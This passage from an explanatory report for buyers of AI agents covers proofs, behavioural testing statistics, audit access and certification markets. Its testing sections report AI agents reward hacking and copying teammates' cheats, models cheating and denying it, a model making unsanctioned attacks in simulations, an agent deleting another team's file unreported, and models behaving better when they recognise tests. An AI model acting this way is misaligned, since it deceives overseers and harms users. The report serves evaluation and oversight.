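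Other designs make it easier to state a limit on the total. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must supply a proof with each action it proposes. In its example, a family sets a travel budget of €2,000. Before each payment, the agent proves that total spending, including fees, will stay within the budget. The agent can choose how to divide the money, but it can't get around the limit by making eleven small payments instead of one large one.

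The parties still have to write a contract that requires what they want. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so an agent could meet every term and still book a useless trip. Their example contract also requires each hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model that both parties chose in advance. The proof shows only that the recorded rating was high enough, and the hotel may have written its description to get a high rating.

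### The record of verified software

Experience with other verified software suggests where a buyer should expect problems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or carry out requests. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers reviewed the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

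| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to networks, disks and clients | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, but found none. Mature systems without proofs had many such bugs. This is good evidence that proofs prevent bugs in the parts they cover, though three research prototypes are a small sample.

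The connecting code was a tiny part of each system, often a few hundred lines, but it contained most of the bugs. In one system, the proof assumed a reliable network, while the software sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. An agent protocol has the same kind of boundary wherever its checkpoint connects to a payment service or a database. If a payment message arrives twice and nothing filters out the copy, the shop may pay an approved refund twice.

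A system can be insecure even when each of its parts has been proved secure, as happened with Wi-Fi. WPA2, which protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, used a handshake to agree on a secret key and a separate method to encrypt data with it. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that researchers had proved both parts secure and that, apart from password guessing, nobody had found a serious attack on the handshake in more than a decade. But an attacker could make a device reinstall a key that it was already using. This reset a counter, so the encryption method reused values that it was supposed to use only once, and the attacker could then decrypt data. The proof about the handshake was still correct, because the key itself stayed secret.

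In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* (2020), researchers tested whether the WPA2 standard's security requirements were sufficient. They built models that were vulnerable to Vanhoef's attack and found that the models met every requirement. They then added a requirement that the vulnerable models failed, and showed that enforcing it stopped the attack. A company could have fully proved that its product met the original requirements and still have sold an insecure device.

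Publishers can also leave buyers unsure which parts of a product the proofs cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that nobody had verified, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and one of these was a wrong constant. Cryspen, which develops libcrux, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of its code is verified yet. A buyer who hears only that the library is "verified" could easily miss that some of its code is not.

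The seL4 developers set a good example by publishing a detailed list of what their proofs assume. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for one family of processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as advertised. The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the model covers every way information could leak, which the developers know is false because the model omits leaks through timing. They therefore limit the conclusion to the channels in the model. An agent supplier could publish a similar list in a page or two.

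Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, is closer to what an agent checkpoint needs. According to Rashie, Amazon modelled Cedar's main components in Lean and proved that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. A manager with no training in logic can understand that statement and decide whether it suits the company. Amazon also tests the Lean model alongside the production software, which is written in another language, to find cases where their results differ. Neither the proof nor the tests show that a customer's own rules are sensible, and if a shop writes a rule that permits every refund, Cedar will apply it.

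Rashie also cites Cedar's average of five microseconds per check as evidence of Lean-Agent's speed. That is how long Amazon's Lean model takes to evaluate a request. Checking a proof about a trade is a different task, so Lean-Agent needs its own measurements.

### What evidence to request

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, for about $467. People still had to supply the top-level statements of what the code should do and a library of trusted facts. The proofs cover the general version of the code but not the versions tuned for particular processors. Because proofs are becoming cheap to produce, a long list of theorems is weaker evidence of care than it used to be, and suppliers have less excuse for proving things only about a model when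 they could prove them about the code.

A buyer can ask for five things:

1. **Proof files that an outsider can build.** The supplier should state the exact versions of the checker and its libraries. McCann publishes Mashin's files with build instructions, so an engineer could rebuild them and find out whether there are 454 theorems or 548.

2. **A list of axioms and other assumptions.** Rocq and Lean can both print the axioms behind a theorem, but someone has to write down the assumptions about the outside world. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording how the parties deal with each assumption: they can prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk or accept it. For the refund agent, the shop might take responsibility for keeping managers' passwords away from the agent, while the supplier monitors for approvals at odd hours.

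3. **Plain-language statements of the main theorems, reviewed by experts in the business.** A compliance officer should see what each theorem allows as well as what it forbids. Showing the officer eleven approved orders of $9 million would reveal a misunderstanding faster than any amount of Lean code. Ciliberto and colleagues propose software that searches for such surprising but permitted outcomes before anyone signs.

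4. **Deliberately broken versions that the proof must reject.** The supplier could remove a check, make the wrapper ignore refusals, or replace a daily limit with a limit on each order. If the theorem is still true of the broken version, it doesn't protect the buyer from that fault. This test would have exposed the gap in the WPA2 requirements, and it shows what Mashin's main safety theorem leaves out.

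5. **Tests that link the model to the code.** These should concentrate on the places where verified software meets everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools for those places that could detect 13 of their 16 bugs. The supplier should run such tests on the version it sells and repeat them after each update. For the refund agent, one good test is to send the same payment message twice and see how much money the customer gets.

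## What tests of the agent itself can show

A proof about the refund agent can cover the $500 limit, but nobody can write a formal specification for everything a shop wants from the agent, such as detecting when a customer lies about a broken kettle. That kind of behaviour needs behavioural tests, in which someone runs the agent and watches what it does. These tests are the most direct evidence a buyer can get about an agent, but it is easy to read too much into them because the buyer cares about runs that haven't happened yet.

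### What a test report should state

A supplier that advertises 3,000 passed tests has told a buyer very little. The buyer needs six facts to judge whether the result applies to its own shop:

| Fact | Example for the refund agent | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Release 4.2, running on a named version of the model | The supplier tested a better model than the one it sells |
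| Tools and permissions | It could read orders and pay refunds, but not issue store credit | The shop's agent has a tool that the tested one lacked |
| Scenarios, and how the tester chose them | 60 scenarios adapted from real complaints | The supplier picked cases it knew the agent could handle |
| Number of runs | 50 runs of each scenario | A handful of runs passes for a thorough test |
| Scoring rule | Any payment above $500 without approval in the payment log is a failure | The scorer trusts the agent's own account of what it did |
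| Who ran the test | An outside laboratory that the supplier paid | The tester had a reason to stop looking early |

A test report should also state which safeguards were in place during the test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, does this well. It names the three OpenAI models that tried to break into a practice company network. It also states that AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

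The number of runs should include every round of testing, because a supplier can otherwise retake a test until it passes. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs has about a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the supplier takes that test four times without changing the agent, the chance of at least one round without a failure rises to about 63%. Most suppliers fix things between rounds, which is a good reason to test. But a fix may address only the scenarios the agent failed and leave the underlying weakness in place.

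Tests are harder to score when an agent cheats. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent, as the refund agent would if it cleared its queue by closing every request unread. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting this. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in a set of coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This makes counts of reward hacking much more dependable, but only for the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

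### How much room a clean result leaves

Even a perfectly scored test with no failures leaves some room for failure, and the amount is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

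p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If each run tests one action and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the bound allows up to ten failures a day. The agent may never fail, but one that failed ten times a day would still pass this test about one time in twenty.

Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one a year would take about 11 million. Testing alone therefore can't provide much assurance about rare disasters. Whether ten failures a day are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. A shop could tolerate ten mistaken $20 refunds much more easily than ten leaked customer files.

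The same rule can be applied to the test counts behind AIUC-1 certificates. If KPMG's roughly 900 tests were independent runs and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.33%, or 33 failures a day at the same volume. Under the same assumptions, the bound for ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests would be about 0.05%. If those tests were split evenly across their 14 risk categories, each category would have about 417 tests and a bound of 0.7%.

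A supplier that reports a failure may still have better evidence than one that reports none. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, which is still half the bound from 900 clean runs. The bound also rises if the scorer misses failures. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs count as only 1,500, and the bound doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

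### Why the true margin is usually wider

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the agent's future work. Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent. The 3,000 runs in the example are 60 scenarios with 50 runs each. If the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3/60, or 5%, which would mean up to 500 failures a day.

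The right figure is between 0.1% and 5%, depending on how much the agent's behaviour varies between repeats. A test with no failures can't narrow this range, because there is no pattern of failures to examine. A buyer with a fixed testing budget should usually choose more scenarios over more repeats.

Agents that work together can also copy each other's failures. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

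Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A shop that runs fifty refund agents with a shared record of closed cases should therefore test them as a group, because a clean result for one agent tested alone is weak evidence of what will happen after another finds a shortcut.

Attackers undermine the second assumption because they look for whatever the testers missed. If one phrasing in 10,000 causes the agent to overpay, ordinary customers might stumble on it once a day, but a fraudster who finds it will use it in every request. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who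 made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 3/n rule also applies to an attacker's chances of success, though real attackers may do better because they learn from each refusal. A useful report on adversarial testing includes how many attempts the testers had and whether they could adapt their attacks as they went.

Updating an agent can make a sound test result obsolete. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated cybersecurity tests before the model's public release, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the software designed to block such attacks, so the finding concerns the model's tendencies, not how often the public version attacks anyone. But a supplier that had tested its agent on an older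 model could not have assumed that the agent would behave at least as well after the upgrade.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key condition stops being true. For the refund agent, a new model or payment tool would be an obvious reason for a finding to lapse.

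### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both Gemini and the humans did better on agents' tasks than on ordinary chats. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2025 figure is probably too low for current ones.

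There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, when they believed they were being tested.

If the refund agent recognises 80% of the test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 600 of the 3,000 runs are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it recognises every run, the test gives no bound on how it treats real customers.

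In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model may have recognised when it was being tested, weakening Anthropic's evidence that it was well behaved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

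Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from real records and searching the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. A shop can also compare the test results with a sample of real refunds. If the agent makes clearly more mistakes with customers than in the test, the test was too easy, too recognisable or both.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion before finishing.

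*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%.

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones. A rate of 62.8% is equivalent to cheating every time in 15.7 scenarios, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them, which a couple of odd scenarios can't explain. But the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is equivalent to less than one scenario of constant cheating, so a single scenario that happened to lead the Claude models to cheat could account for all of it.

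An average cheating rate also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. GPT-6.2 Astra would average 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. For a buyer whose work resembled that one scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%.

Buyers can best use the tracker to question a supplier's choice of model. All the models ran the same scenarios under the same scoring rule, and Gray Swan wrote the tests rather than the developers. The exact model matters, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. A supplier that builds a payment agent on a model with a rate above 50% should have a good explanation.

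But the tracker didn't test the supplier's agent, which has its own instructions, tools and payment limits. With a well-designed checkpoint, an agent built on a model with an 8% rate could be safer than a carelessly designed one built on a model with a 0.8% rate. The rate also counts trivial and destructive shortcuts equally. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so a buyer can't check how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

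Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in AISI's tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. This result is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, because the tasks differed and a model counts as having cheated even if it did so in only one of a hundred runs.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for settings with higher stakes. Anthropic's research in August offers some support. According to InternetUA, it found that models which learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well when the stakes are higher. A model that rarely cheats when tidying files may still do something harmful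 when a large payment depends on it, and a buyer would need tests of that situation to find out.

### How access limits an auditor's conclusions

A tester who can only send requests to an agent and read its replies has to take a lot on trust. For instance, the supplier could route the tester's requests to a better model, and the replies alone might not reveal it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much auditors of a frontier AI developer take on trust. Depending on the level and scope, auditors might need access to staff, records of company decisions, and a model's internals and training process.

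| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor may conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is accurate | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How well the company manages risk more broadly | A near-term goal for leading developers |
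| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, with a wider view of systems and processes | Firmer findings about the whole company, without excluding serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to check for deception by the company | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The contributors include staff of AIUC and METR, which could gain work if audits became more common, though according to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The levels are a fairly modest claim, since they imply that nobody can yet rule out serious deception by a frontier developer. A supplier of refund agents is much simpler to audit, but a buyer can still ask which conclusions of any test report would be wrong if the supplier had misled the tester.

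METR's tests of GPT-5 show that inside information can affect how much a test result can be trusted. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, though that extra confidence depended partly on OpenAI's honesty.

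In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's workings, while private firms under public oversight handle tests from the outside. This proposal is reasonable but unproven, because the case studies describe who does the auditing in each industry and don't measure which arrangement works best.

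### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of that claim. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no test results of their own to check its argument against.

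Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic's feedback, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training, which might have reassured buyers more. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

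The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. The examples didn't overturn the conclusion that risk was low, but they made it depend more on the models' limited abilities.

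That support weakens as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A finding of low risk that depends on what models can't do therefore needs an early expiry date.

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The reviewers of the August report had started work under the earlier terms, without this access. METR had high access for its assessment of research acceleration, published in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

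METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted the evidence. Readers of the November assessment therefore have the judgment of people who saw a great deal of evidence, but can't check most of the reasons for it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell where they are relying on METR's word.

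## Why certification markets fail, and how far certificates predict conduct

Most buyers of an AI agent will see a certificate that the supplier chose and paid for, not a review as detailed as METR's. Economists have studied this arrangement in markets from used cars to bonds, and their models help explain when a certificate is informative. Researchers have also measured what happened to pollution audits and website privacy seals when the companies under review paid for them.

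### When buyers can't see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car should find a buyer. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars have the same price.

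At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth $1,000 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the remaining cars are worth an average of about $560 to buyers. At any price p up to $2,000, the cars on offer are worth an average of ¾p to buyers, so nobody trades.

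If buyers can't distinguish a supplier's carefully tested agent from a careless rival's, the supplier can't charge more for it and has little reason to keep testing. Akerlof counts honest sellers' loss of their market among the costs of dishonesty, along with the money buyers lose on bad goods.

AI agents differ somewhat from Akerlof's used cars. A buyer can try an agent before signing a contract, and the trial will reveal everyday faults. The seller may not know how often its agent fails in rare situations, so a good test can inform the seller as well as the buyer.

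Certificates could solve Akerlof's problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, but competing certificates can recreate it. A buyer who can't judge an AI agent usually can't judge a standard with 50 controls either. If strict and lax schemes look alike to buyers, suppliers have no reason to pay for the strict one.

### What a pass is worth

The more often unsound vendors get a certificate, the less it should reassure a buyer. Suppose 1,000 vendors of AI agents, 700 of them sound, all apply to two certification schemes, one lax and one strict. Both schemes pass 95% of the sound vendors, but the lax scheme passes 60% of the unsound ones and the strict scheme passes 10%.

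| | Lax scheme | Strict scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sound vendors certified, out of 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Unsound vendors certified, out of 300 | 180 | 30 |
| Chance that a certified vendor is sound | 79% | 96% |
| Share of applicants refused | 15.5% | 30.5% |

Before seeing any certificate, a buyer would give a vendor a 70% chance of being sound. The lax certificate raises that to 79%, which is 665/(665 + 180), and the strict one raises it to 96%, which is 665/(665 + 30). Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if sound vendors are more likely to get it than unsound ones. If a scheme passed 95% of both groups, the buyer's estimate would stay at 70%.

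Nobody can publish the pass rate for unsound vendors, because nobody knows for certain which vendors are unsound. But a scheme does know what share of applicants it refuses, and that share puts a ceiling on the value of its certificate. Suppose 70% of applicants are sound and the scheme refuses a share r of all applicants. Even if every refused vendor is unsound, the share of certified vendors that are sound can't exceed:

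0.7 / (1 − r)

TRUSTe (2006), which ran a well-known privacy seal for websites, reported that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification. An AI scheme with that refusal rate would have a ceiling of about 80%, however skilled its reviewers were.

A low refusal rate can have innocent causes. Weak vendors may avoid a scheme they know is strict, and applicants may fix their faults during certification. TRUSTe said that every site it certified had to change something first, and AIUC's staff help suppliers close gaps before the audit. A scheme should therefore publish how many vendors applied, withdrew, failed, or passed only after making changes, and what those changes were. A scheme that refused nobody could still be valuable if it turned 300 unsound vendors into sound ones, but buyers should expect evidence of that improvement.

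### Why certifiers reveal so little

Certifiers usually know much more than they publish. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a certifier with no competitors and found that, in a range of settings, its best choice is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

A certifier can earn more by publishing only a pass than by publishing exact scores, as an invented example shows. Three suppliers have agents worth $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 to buyers, and so many other agents on the market are worthless that buyers will pay nothing for an uncertified one. The certifier charges every supplier the same fee. If it publishes exact scores, each agent sells for what it is worth. The certifier can then charge $40,000 and keep all three clients, or charge $60,000 and keep two, so it earns at most $120,000. If it publishes only that the three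 agents passed, buyers can't tell them apart and pay the average, $60,000, for each. The certificate is now worth $60,000 to every supplier, so the certifier can charge all three nearly that much and earn nearly $180,000.

But Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. For example, a rival could offer the $80,000 supplier an exact score for $50,000, leaving it with $30,000 instead of almost nothing. Once that supplier switches, a plain pass is worth only $50,000, so the $60,000 supplier wants a score too.

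In other product markets, certifiers that give pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the label that US rules require on large appliances gives the actual figures.

Lizzeri's model suggests that if AI schemes compete for the best suppliers, some will begin to publish scores for each type of risk. So far, suppliers such as KPMG have tended to advertise passes and test counts instead. Buyers can already ask suppliers for detailed results, because a supplier with excellent results has good reason to share them under a confidentiality agreement.

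Even a certificate that reports only a pass has some value. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to produce good quality, though less than if buyers could see quality for themselves.

### How suppliers choose a scheme

Suppliers can also choose who judges them. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study sponsors who need an endorsement to persuade users of the value of their products and ideas. In the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, certifiers differ in how they weigh the sponsor's interests against quality for users.

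In this model, the sponsor of an attractive product can choose a lenient certifier, as the two imaginary schemes show. Suppose a buyer will sign a contract only if at least 80% confident that a vendor is sound. If the buyer is already 75% confident in a famous vendor, the lax certificate raises that to 83%, so the vendor doesn't need the strict one. If the buyer is only 40% confident in an unknown start-up, the lax certificate raises that to just 51%, so the start-up needs the strict one, which raises it to 86%.

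When several AI standards compete, lax and strict schemes may survive side by side. A list of famous clients is poor evidence that a scheme is strict, because famous suppliers have the least need for a strict certificate. A buyer who accepts several certificates as equivalent lets each supplier choose the easiest one.

### Shopping for a favourable result

A supplier might also approach several assessors and show buyers only the best result. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this behaviour in the credit ratings market. In the model, a rating agency sets a fee, examines an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the agency to publish the rating. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, but others take every rating at face value.

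A credit rating agency that finds a bad investment can report it honestly and lose the fee, because the issuer won't buy the rating, or it can inflate the rating and collect the fee. It inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation, which is the chance that investors catch it multiplied by the future profits it would then lose. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. They are also more likely for clients that bring the agency a lot of business.

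In much of the model, two rating agencies produce a worse outcome than one because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating, although investors could in principle learn more from two.

Shopping for assessors makes certificates less reliable even if every assessor is honest. Suppose an unsound vendor approaches five assessors, each as strict as the strict scheme and each with an independent 10% chance of passing it. The vendor's chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Nearly every sound vendor will also pass at least one assessment. If all vendors shop like this, the chance that a certified vendor is sound falls from 96% to about 85%.

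Lizzeri is much more optimistic about competition than Bolton and colleagues. One difference is that Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose, while the rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model do not. Another is that the ratings model includes investors who trust too easily.

The AI assurance market currently looks closer to the ratings model. Many buyers are new to it, and a supplier can drop an assessor without telling them. Reputation may also be a weaker check than in the ratings model, which assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied. When an AI agent leaks data, outsiders may never learn whether the assessor missed the fault or ignored it.

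In the model, making issuers pay upfront removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around for the most favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating they produce. An AI buyer can get some of the same benefit by asking a supplier to list every assessment it has started in the past two years, including any it abandoned.

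### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much these incentives can distort audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons to measure air and water pollution.

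The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

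The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
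4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made check visits to a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

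Auditors' reports under the old system were very inaccurate. For particulates, the smoke and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, compared with 41% in the check visits. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of readings from the check visits. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a number in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

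Across all the pollutants, the approximate results were:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to check visits | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a report of compliance was true about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new rules.

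The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

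Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so bad auditors alone can't explain the false reports. A certification scheme can't rely only on recruiting reputable auditors, because a reputable firm may also report differently when its client can replace it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the check visits, so some false reporting continued. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

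An AI scheme could copy the check visits fairly easily for tests of behaviour by having a second laboratory rerun a random fifth of the scenarios on the same version of the agent. Rechecking an auditor's opinion of a company's risk management would be harder, because there is no measurement to repeat. A low price can also be a warning, as it was in Gujarat. If a supplier paid less than the audit should cost, the auditor may not have done all the work.

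The plants had more to lose from an honest audit report than most AI suppliers do. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits. An AI supplier that fails an audit may lose a certificate and some sales, but it can usually keep operating.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

A seal can also attract the companies that deserve it least. Microsoft and eBay displayed TRUSTe's privacy seal. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, where Edelman sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and checked for spyware by installing the programs that sites offered.

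Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Edelman still found a difference after allowing for popularity and type of site, and after limiting the comparison to sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

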